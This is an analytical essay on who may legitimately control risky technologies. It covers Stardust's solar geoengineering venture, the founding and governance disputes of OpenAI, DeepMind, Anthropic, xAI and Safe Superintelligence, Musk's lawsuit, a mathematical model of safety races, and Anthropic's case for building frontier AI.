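Make Sunsets, an American start-up, sells "cooling credits" and uses the money to release sulphur dioxide from balloons. In 2022 its founder launched balloons from Mexico without asking the government. They carried only a few grams, too little to have any effect, but Mexico responded in 2023 by banning such experiments (24 Kanal's *Компанія Stardust винайшла нову частинку для затемнення Сонця*). The company had 13 months of cash left in December 2026, according to the headline of Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

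Harvard University's SCoPEx experiment was also tiny. Behind the Black's *Scientists to pollute atmosphere to stop global warming*, a hostile blog post quoting a news report, describes a plan for two balloon flights that would release plumes of about 100 grams of calcium carbonate. In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon in Sweden without releasing anything. The indigenous Saami people and others objected, and an outside advisory committee set up by Harvard recommended waiting until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

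The project that accepted an outside check never flew, but Make Sunsets flew without asking anyone. Stardust was closer to Make Sunsets. Its 2023 presentation included photographs of a light aircraft releasing "test particles" over an Israeli runway, on a flight the public had heard nothing about.

### The company's case

Yedvab argues that in ten years governments may need to cool the planet quickly, and that it would be irresponsible not to have a tested system ready. Universities have been slow to provide one. Harvard and the University of Washington both halted outdoor work after local opposition. Yedvab says philanthropy could not have paid for a programme of Stardust's size. He compares the company to drug makers, who develop medicines with private money but can sell them only with a regulator's approval.

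This argument is serious because there is too little public research. If governments don't fund the work, a desperate one might someday use a crude method that nobody has studied properly.

But universities were slow partly because people near the experiments could object. Mathiesen and Hiar write that Stardust and its investors were betting on a start-up's freedom from a university's "social and bureaucratic constraints". For SCoPEx, those constraints included listening to the Saami. The need for a tested option also doesn't show that a private company should own it. David Keith, who helped create Harvard's programme, told Yedvab's team only that they should not be a for-profit company.

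The comparison with medicines is weaker still. A drug company can test a pill on a few hundred volunteers and stop if they fall ill, but Waxman and colleagues concede that no laboratory or small outdoor experiment can determine how deployment would affect the climate. They propose starting with less than a tenth of the full dimming, measuring the effect on sunlight and adjusting the spraying month by month. But they also cite research suggesting that natural swings in regional weather could hide the effects for years or decades. A country that suffered a drought during that time might never learn whether the particles had caused it.

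### Secrecy, money and the people underneath

Before May 2026, Stardust usually asked scientists to sign a non-disclosure agreement before showing them its work. Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist at Cornell University, refused to sign and could not get answers to many of his questions. Yedvab replied that most of the scientists the company approached had signed, and that the patent process limited what he could reveal.

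The disclosure in May answered part of this complaint. It also showed that the secrecy had delayed useful criticism, because within days experts had found specific problems, which SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* collected. Ali Akherati of the research charity Reflective noted that the company had measured chemical reactions at room temperature, although the stratosphere is far colder. He also expected sulphuric acid already in the stratosphere to coat the particles and cancel some of their advantages. Keith praised the work on coatings but thought the method of dispersing particles was still a few orders of magnitude short of what deployment would need.

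The company's summary called the silica particle "fully bio-safe", but its dispersal paper, *Efficient dispersal of submicron solid particles for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), cited the biosafety evaluation as "in preparation". Yedvab told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2025 that the company would publish all its research "without any exception". Outsiders can check what the company publishes, but they can't tell whether it has left out a bad result.

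Stardust's secrecy matters more because the company has a financial stake in what its research finds. If the research proved that the particles were too dangerous to use, the public would learn something valuable, but the investors would lose their $75 million. The investors could make money by selling the company before anyone used the particles, but a buyer would pay well only if it expected governments to use them. In *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet*, Temple quotes the economist Gernot Wagner's warning that venture capital could "drive the timelines" even if Stardust is willing to wait.

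Yedvab answers that the technology needs "an horizon of decades" and that governments will set the pace. One investor, Maex Ament, accepts that nobody may ever use it. That may well be sincere, but the 2023 presentation proposed possibly selling the company two years before the first large-scale demonstration. After a sale, the people who made the promises might no longer be in charge when keeping them became expensive. This is a problem for premise 4, that the group's good judgement and motives will last.

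The people who would live under the particles have no part in this. In April 2026 Stardust published its own guiding principles, which it said leading experts had helped to develop. Shuchi Talati, who runs a charity that promotes public debate on the subject, objected in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* that the principles included no independent verification. Her charity, the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, argues more broadly in *Reading the Signals* that "legitimacy is not something one can author for oneself". Yedvab replies that the company is only offering proposals for discussion, and that governments will decide whether, when and how to use the technology.

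### What a patent controls

A trade secret keeps others out only until somebody discovers or leaks it. A patent owner publishes the invention, and in return the state forbids others to use it without permission, usually for 20 years. In Hohfeld's terms, a patent gives its owner a claim against others but no privilege to use the invention, so Stardust could stop a rival from making its particle but would still need permission to spray it.

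A patent on the particle would not give Stardust control over every way of dimming the sun. Nobody owns sulphur dioxide, and Keith thinks any rational plan would start with sulphates, because scientists understand their risks better. Stardust would come close to exclusive control only if governments ruled sulphates out.

The company has some influence over that decision. Its proposed safety requirements include limits on heating the stratosphere and on ozone loss caused by extra sulphate. These limits would probably be hard to meet with sulphates at full scale, and the company designed its own particles to meet them. A Washington consultancy is helping the company to shape future regulations, and the company spent $260,000 on lobbying in the first part of 2025. The limits may still be good. Marianna Linz, an expert on the stratosphere, called many of the company's principles and requirements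 reasonable, though she found some of the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". But Visioni warned against a "beauty contest" between particles in which the company with the most to gain writes the rules.

### Whether selling only to governments settles who decides

In the 1940s American officials could justify haste and secrecy by pointing to Germany and then to the Soviet Union. Stardust can't point to a similar enemy. No expert who spoke to Mathiesen and Hiar knew of an advanced Chinese programme, and a Pentagon panel had dismissed the idea of a billionaire secretly cooling the planet, since flying hundreds of aircraft would need a major country's support. Global warming is a good reason to hurry, but if anything it is a reason to share the formula with as many laboratories as possible. The remaining reason for exclusive control is commercial, since investors might not pay for the research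 without it.

Other people can still treat Stardust as the rival. Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations climate official, agreed to advise the company in 2024 partly because, in his words, "It is happening", whether people liked it or not. After the papers came out, a former California regulator argued that governments must not fall behind the venture capitalists.

Yedvab does not claim that his company has better judgement than everyone else. He told Mathiesen and Hiar, "You don't need to trust us," because others would have to test and verify the technology. His position is more modest than Truman's claim to hold the bomb in trust, and it leaves the decision with governments, some of which voters can remove. But the company has also promised to refuse irresponsible customers, so it would still have to judge which governments are responsible.

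A government has authority over its own citizens, but not over the people in other countries whom the cooling would also affect. If the United States hired Stardust, farmers in the Sahel could lose their rain without having a vote. The promise to wait for "global governments" does not specify how many are needed, and Mathiesen and Hiar understood from Yedvab that deployment could begin this decade if the company found a single government client. If any one of several governments could buy the system, the most optimistic one would decide for the rest, which is the unilateralist's curse again. No international body is ready to decide instead. In 2024 the UN Environment Assembly failed for the second time to agree even on a group of experts to study the subject.

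The promise therefore moves the question of authority from the company to its customer. It would come much closer to resolving that question if the company could sell only after a broad group of countries, including those most likely to be harmed, had agreed. Yedvab says his model is the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer.

To make the company's restraint more binding, Pasztor had advised it to declare publicly that it would not deploy the technology until there was enough research, and to consider handing control of it to a philanthropy. Yedvab replied to the first suggestion that it was not for companies to tell policymakers which mechanisms to adopt. But Pasztor had asked the company to bind only itself, and within five months it was publishing proposals on what policymakers should require.

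Any agreement would also have to cover what happens after spraying begins. Waxman and colleagues want the dimming to fall to about 37 per cent of its former level within a year of the last flight, and to almost nothing within about five. Operators could then end the dimming quickly if something went wrong, but whoever controls the flights could also threaten to stop them and expose everyone else to rapid warming. Pasztor has warned of "extortion". Yedvab answered that governments already have ways to stop contractors from overcharging. Those would protect the government that signed the contract, but a country that had not signed it would face the same rapid warming and have no contract to enforce.

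## AI companies founded because others were not trusted

Unlike Stardust, the founders of the best-known AI companies could point to a rival that would handle their technology worse, and several of them pointed to a company they had helped to build.

The founders worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Many of them expected it to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The table shows whose judgement they doubted and what safeguard they offered.

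| Company | Whose judgement the founders doubted | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010, sold in 2014) | Google's, as the new owner | An ethics board and a ban on military use |
| OpenAI (2015) | Google's and DeepMind's | A nonprofit whose board must approve dangerous releases |
| Anthropic (2021) | That of OpenAI's leaders | A legal duty to weigh public benefit alongside profit |
| xAI (2023) | OpenAI's and Google's | An AI that seeks the truth |
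| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | That of companies under commercial pressure | No products before a safe superintelligence |

### Google buys DeepMind and OpenAI answers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. When they sold it to Google in 2014, they asked for a ban on military use and an ethics board to oversee the technology. Google agreed, but after the sale the founders had to rely on Google to enforce these limits on itself. Google never announced who sat on the board. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure, and in 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

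On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If so, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then headed. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Altman began with premise 1 of the superior-judgement claim, that someone will build the technology anyway. He did not say why Google would do worse with it, and Musk did not ask.

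A month later Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". This would have been a guardianship in Robert Dahl's sense, and nobody outside the five could have overruled them. By November the plan was a nonprofit whose board would have to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

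OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015 and promised to spread AI widely. Three weeks later, someone whose name does not appear in the released emails warned Musk that giving AI research away might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

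Within a month of announcing the company, OpenAI's founders had gone from justifying building the technology to justifying keeping it from others. Greg Brockman, another founder, made a different argument in answers he drafted for Wired magazine in March 2016. He wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This argument supports sharing the science, and it becomes weaker as the company withholds more.

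### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That week he also told colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Arthur Compton had reasoned similarly about German physicists in 1942. If every company follows Musk's rule, each will race against rivals it believes are stronger than they really are.

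By 2017 OpenAI's leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power, which a nonprofit could hardly raise. In July Musk forwarded an article about China's plans to lead the world in AI and called it perhaps "another reason to change course". China had joined Google as a rival, much as the Soviet Union had once replaced Germany, and competition with it was also an argument for what the founders already wanted to do.

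In 2017, OpenAI's founders discussed turning it into a business. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk asked for a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. In an email that September, he said he would "unequivocally have initial control", but he expected his influence to fall quickly to about a quarter of the votes on a board of up to sixteen.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it would therefore be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had told them that he did not want to control AGI. But he had also said that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge.

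Their objection resembles Philip Pettit's point about the slave with a kind master. It was about what Musk would be able to do, so his good intentions could not resolve it. It also concerned premise 4, that a group's judgement and motives will hold up under pressure. They raised it even though they said they badly wanted to work with him.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman said they could not fully trust Altman's judgement because they did not understand why he also wanted to be chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motive. They also admitted that they had not pressed Musk about control because they had let the hope of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions.

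Musk replied to the "Honest Thoughts" email nine minutes later, saying that discussions were over. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a message in which an associate of Musk said that Altman's trust in Brockman and Sutskever also fell a good deal during the negotiations. OpenAI published the "Honest Thoughts" email to defend itself against Musk in court, so it had strong reason to choose emails that made him look bad. This email is more credible than most because it is also unflattering to Altman.

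### The promise to stop and assist

Before leaving in February 2018, Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that the company's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". He wrote that to keep it, they should try their best to remain a nonprofit, work harder on safety, and refuse to destroy the world in a close race.

The charter that OpenAI published that April went further. Under it, OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

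OpenAI's promise to help a rival was the only safeguard in this history that would have taken a competitor out of the race when the race was most dangerous. By making it, OpenAI also conceded that someone else's judgement might be good enough. But OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival deserved the help. A rival with a 60 per cent chance of success within two years would be close enough to success to meet the test, but OpenAI could still say that the rival did not care enough about safety, as OpenAI's founders had said of DeepMind. A company founded out of distrust of the others is likely to find few that qualify, and OpenAI has never announced that one did.

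OpenAI may also have needed permission from Microsoft, an investor, to keep its promise in full. The evidence for this is thin. According to an unsigned online summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, the companies' 2019 deal let Microsoft block mergers, and Dario Amodei, who had helped to write the charter, found the provision.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a business that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board would control it. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A year earlier, Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times.

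### Three more companies

In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They thought OpenAI had drifted from its mission, according to the New York Times feature excerpted in *Linkpost*.

Musk registered xAI in March 2023. The same month he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's latest model for at least six months. In a television interview that April, he complained that OpenAI was training its chatbot to be politically correct and that Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take safety seriously. He proposed a "maximum truth-seeking AI", which he said would be unlikely to wipe out humans because it would find them interesting. This safeguard depends entirely on the AI's character and gives no outsider any power over the company. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had registered as a benefit corporation, with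 a duty to consider the public good, and had dropped that status by May 2024. By then Musk had sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its mission.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month later, with "one goal and one product". The announcement said the company's business model would protect its work on safety from short-term commercial pressure, and that it would advance AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It did not criticise OpenAI by name. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in 2025, before it had sold anything. That November, Sutskever said in an interview that he had come to see more value in letting people experience powerful AI gradually, so the company may not keep its promise of a single product.

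### The board fires Altman

Altman told a conference in June 2023 that no one person should be trusted with this technology and that it was important that "the board can fire me". That autumn, Sutskever sent three other board members secret memos about whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company, according to the New Yorker article reposted in reallyducksoup's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026). Sutskever and those three members removed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

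Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in firing Altman. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) calls this a purge.

In the 2017 negotiations, Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought a company close to AGI would matter far more than any individual. When hundreds of employees later threatened to leave together, the threat proved powerful, but it protected the chief executive from the board. The employees also had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

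The directors may have been wrong about Altman, and they explained themselves so poorly that it was hard to side with them. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in 2024 that they had acted because they no longer trusted him, not because they worried about product safety. But the safeguard was supposed to work whether or not employees and investors agreed with the board. Andrew Marantz, who co-wrote the New Yorker article, says in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman constantly compares himself to Oppenheimer, but that Oppenheimer, unlike Altman, never got his position back.

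### What survived the restructuring

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Sutskever and a colleague, to work out how to control superintelligence. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. The company disbanded the team in 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that the team never received that share.

At the end of 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan after campaigners objected and the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened. In October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors.

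Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by campaigners who had opposed the original plan, compares the old arrangements with the new ones. The safeguards it counts as surviving include the independent majority on the board, the promise to stop and assist, and supervision by the attorneys general, who attached 20 requirements to the deal. But the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI once the company develops it, and investors' returns are no longer capped. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had cited the cap and the promise to assist as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

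Other commitments faded more quietly:

- In 2024 OpenAI cut its official mission statement to one sentence that does not mention safety, as Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found by comparing successive versions.
- On 26 April 2026 Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five new principles. They say that OpenAI expects to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further at times, but not that it will stop competing.
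- The next day, a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once it achieved AGI also appeared to lapse, according to Willison (2026).

Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. That may go too far, since the charter containing that promise was still on the company's website in August. But a newer official document omits the promise, so a rival could not safely rely on it.

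Of these safeguards, supervision by the attorneys general comes closest to an outside check, because they are independent of the company and can take it to court. They have this role because state law has long made them responsible for protecting charities' assets, not because any of the founders devised it.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making business without his knowledge. Musk wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit (Ruwitch, 2026).

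The emails weakened both sides' positions. In 2015 Musk had drafted an announcement that called OpenAI "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". But a few weeks earlier he had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it, and in 2017 he registered a for-profit company to take over OpenAI's work. OpenAI also pointed out that he now ran a competitor. Even if Musk was hypocritical, he could still be right that OpenAI broke its promises.

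The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality", and his lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

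Time limits on lawsuits protect people from having to defend themselves after memories have faded, but they work poorly when a company loosens a promise gradually. An early change may look too small to sue over, and the deadline may have passed by the time the changes add up to something serious. Musk was also an unusual plaintiff, since few people who care about a charity's mission can afford a three-week trial against two of the world's richest companies.

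### A model of the race

Each of these companies said it wanted safe AI, and each also had to keep up with the others. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of that situation. It assumes that:

- there are *n* teams, each with a capability *c* drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*;
- each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety);
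- the team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI;
- that AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*;
- a team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds.

Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means ability matters much more than cutting corners, because giving up every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score.

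Suppose North has a capability of 0.8 and South 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. If both take every precaution, North wins with a score of −0.2 to South's −0.4. But South can overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. North then cuts its own safety to get back in front, South cuts again, and so on.

The two laboratories, North and South, stop cutting safety when South no longer gains by overtaking. To win, South has to be 0.2 less safe than North. If North's safety level is *s* and enmity is *e*, South gets *s* − 0.2 by overtaking and (1 − *e*)*s* by letting North win. These are equal when *s* = 0.2/*e*. With enmity at 1, North, the more capable laboratory, wins with a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent even though neither laboratory wanted to be reckless. If enmity falls to 0.5, North's safety level doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls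 to 60 per cent.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 5 | 5 teams, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
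| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More enmity always makes things worse or leaves them unchanged. For example, the 0 per cent in the first cell becomes 50 per cent if enmity rises to 1. More teams usually make things worse as well.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, and so does a team that knows it is weak. Teams could still share records of accidents without losing this benefit, because the records need not reveal how capable the teams are. The uninformed teams in the model also do not imagine the worst about each other, whereas Musk advised his colleagues to do so.

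### When another team does not add to the danger

The table contains two exceptions to the rule about the number of teams. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams, or zero once *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, up to ten teams could compete without any of them having a reason to cut corners.

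The other exception arises when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

If everyone's capability is known, the effect of a newcomer depends on where it finishes. Take North at 0.8 and South at 0.6 again, with enmity at 1, and add a third laboratory called East:

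- If East's capability is 0.5, nothing changes, because North's lead over South is still 0.2.
- If it is 0.9, East leads by only 0.1 and the risk rises from 80 to 90 per cent.
- If it is 1.5, East leads by 0.7 and the risk falls to 30 per cent.

If East has a capability of 0.9 but refuses to give up any precautions, its score is −0.1, and it loses to North, which is still racing South at a safety level of 0.2. The risk stays at 80 per cent. In this model, a scrupulous newcomer helps only if it is far enough ahead to win without giving up any precautions.

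OpenAI faced this problem in 2018. Musk put its chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind at zero without a dramatic change, and the model suggests that a company so far behind would do little harm. Catching up would take billions of dollars and would narrow the leader's margin. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, also saw a danger in staying behind. He wrote that if OpenAI could not compete but kept publishing its research, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy everything and use it on a larger scale.

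A reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected to the model, arguing that a team may need some precautions just to make an AI that works. If so, precautions would sometimes raise a team's score. The model also has no regulator, and because it treats the number of teams as fixed, it cannot represent a newcomer provoking others into racing harder.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss that last point mainly as it applies to countries. People who favour racing tend to see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these payoffs leave out much of the risk of a catastrophe, which would hurt the winner too, and that a country's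 own racing makes its opponent more likely to race. The founders of AI companies mostly treated their rivals' plans as something they could not affect.

### Whether the newcomers were racers or restraints

On one reading, each new company just added another competitor to the race. OpenAI's founders started it because they distrusted Google and wanted someone else to be first. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried out a chatbot of their own. Google had been investing heavily in AI for years and might have released one before long anyway, but OpenAI's release gave it a reason to rush.

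The other reading is that the newcomers made the race safer. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, hoped for "a safety race" in which companies would compete to have the safest model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies on dangerous capabilities after Anthropic did, which is some evidence for this. But a company can publish a policy without acting more safely, and OpenAI's record shows that a company can weaken its commitments while its rivals are still making theirs.

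The second reading is stronger on domination. No company had a monopoly on advanced AI by 2026, and OpenAI's founding is one reason. But a new competitor can make domination less likely while making accidents more likely. Suppose a single company would have a 30 per cent chance of dominating the world and a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while with several competing companies the chances would be 5 and 20 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, competition is better, because its risks add up to 25 rather than 35. If a disaster is twice as bad as domination, competition is worse, because its weighted total is 45 rather than 40. As with Dahl's two nuclear strategies, technical knowledge does not settle which weighting is right.

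The fear of domination can make accidents more likely. Someone who thinks a rival would become a dictator sees the rival's success as almost as bad as a disaster, which the model represents as an enmity close to 1. Some extra risk may be worth taking to stop the rival if the fear is justified, but if it is exaggerated, everyone bears that risk for nothing. The founders had little solid evidence about what Hassabis would do with AGI.

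Altman wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that his new principles promise wide access to AI but do not mention a range of competing suppliers. Wide access is a weaker check than the one Brockman described ten years earlier, which required agents with roughly equal capabilities, because customers who can use a model only on its owner's terms can do little to restrain the owner. Altman also wants democratic processes to make the key decisions, but Barkett points out that these firms have no formal democratic accountability.

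The case for founding a new competitor also gets weaker each time someone uses it, even if each group of founders believes it is the most careful. By 2015 Google had bought DeepMind and had no close rival, so a second strong company could do a lot to prevent one firm from dominating. By the time Musk founded xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already competing. Another company could add little protection against domination, but it could still shrink the leader's lead.

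## Anthropic's case for building what it warns about

Anthropic's leaders accept that competition can make AI more dangerous. They argue that their company has made AI safer, because how developers build it matters as much as whether they build it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has made this case in several essays, including *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

### Why the company says it has to be near the front

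Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Many groups can build powerful AI, so a careful company that stayed out would lose its influence without preventing anything. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

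This might explain why a careful company would build AI, but not why it would build some of the most capable AI in the world. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some dangers appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need to study such models. Amodei's later essays rely more on Anthropic's influence over other companies. He describes a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices because recruits, customers and journalists come to expect them. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

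The research argument only requires Anthropic to be close behind the leaders. The company says it trained its first Claude model in early 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it. The argument from influence is a reason to lead. Amodei admits "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. By September 2026 the technology writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought other companies would find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

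### What Jensen Huang said and what Amodei denied

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has accused Amodei of making a much bolder claim. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). Anthropic replied that Amodei had never said this and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would cover Anthropic too.

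Amodei was angrier on a podcast that July. He said the claim that he thought only he could build AI safely, and therefore wanted to control the industry, was "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Huang had not said in Paris that Amodei wanted control.

In the remarks Nolan quotes, Huang cited nothing that Amodei had said. Nvidia also had an interest in the quarrel, since Amodei wants to stop the sale of advanced chips to China. But Anthropic has interests too. Critics say its warnings and OpenAI's could entrench both companies' market positions, according to Axios (2026).

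Amodei has also named companies like his own as a danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he ranked those he feared might use AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He found it "somewhat awkward" to include AI companies, but thought one could use its products to brainwash its customers. He also doubted that ordinary corporate governance could control such companies.

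Amodei does claim to be better than some rivals. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his co-founders left OpenAI because they felt its leaders did not take the risks seriously. On the podcast he said that safety work fails unless a company's leaders are trustworthy and sincere. This is the weaker version of premise 3, that the group's judgement is better than a likely rival's. It could support building AI but not keeping it from everyone else. He wants to deny chips to Chinese developers on the grounds that their government is autocratic, not that his company is wiser.

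### When joining the race lowers the risk

Even if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, joining them could increase the danger. Suppose that:

- *r* is the chance of catastrophe if a rival leads;
- *q* is the chance of catastrophe if the company leads;
- *s* is the chance that the company will lead if it joins;
- *a* is the risk added by a faster race.

If the company stays out, the risk is *r*. If it joins, the risk is *sq* + (1 − *s*)*r* + *a*, or *r* − *s*(*r* − *q*) + *a*. Joining therefore lowers the risk only if *s*(*r* − *q*) is greater than *a*.

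For example, if *r* is 20 per cent, *q* is 15 per cent and *s* is 0.3, joining lowers the risk by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 percentage points. If the faster race adds 2 points, the overall risk rises from 20 to 20.5 per cent, even though the company really is more careful than its rivals.

The table shows how many points of risk the company could add before joining did more harm than good, with *r* still at 20 per cent.

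| Risk if the company leads | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and the founders have to estimate *q* for themselves. If they think it is 10 per cent when it is really 15, they will accept up to 3 points of added risk for a gain of 1.5. Psychological research on moral self-assessment suggests that they are more likely to underestimate *q* than to overestimate it.

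The formula leaves out the race to the top. Suppose the company's example, and the laws it supports, make a leading rival safer by 2 points. The rival leads 70 per cent of the time, so this lowers the overall risk by another 1.4 points. The total reduction is then 2.9 points, which is more than the 2 points of added risk, so the overall risk falls to 19.1 per cent. If the company instead makes its rivals more reckless, the extra term is negative.

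Leading may not be the best way to have this influence. In a footnote, Amodei says that the race to the top also works for a company that isn't in front, though less powerfully. A company that stays slightly behind might have only a 5 per cent chance of leading and make rivals safer by 1.5 points instead of 2, but add only half a point to the risk. The overall risk would then be about 18.8 per cent, slightly lower than if it had tried to lead. The blogger thezvi similarly argues, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that this is a poor trade if even the most careful company is not careful enough.

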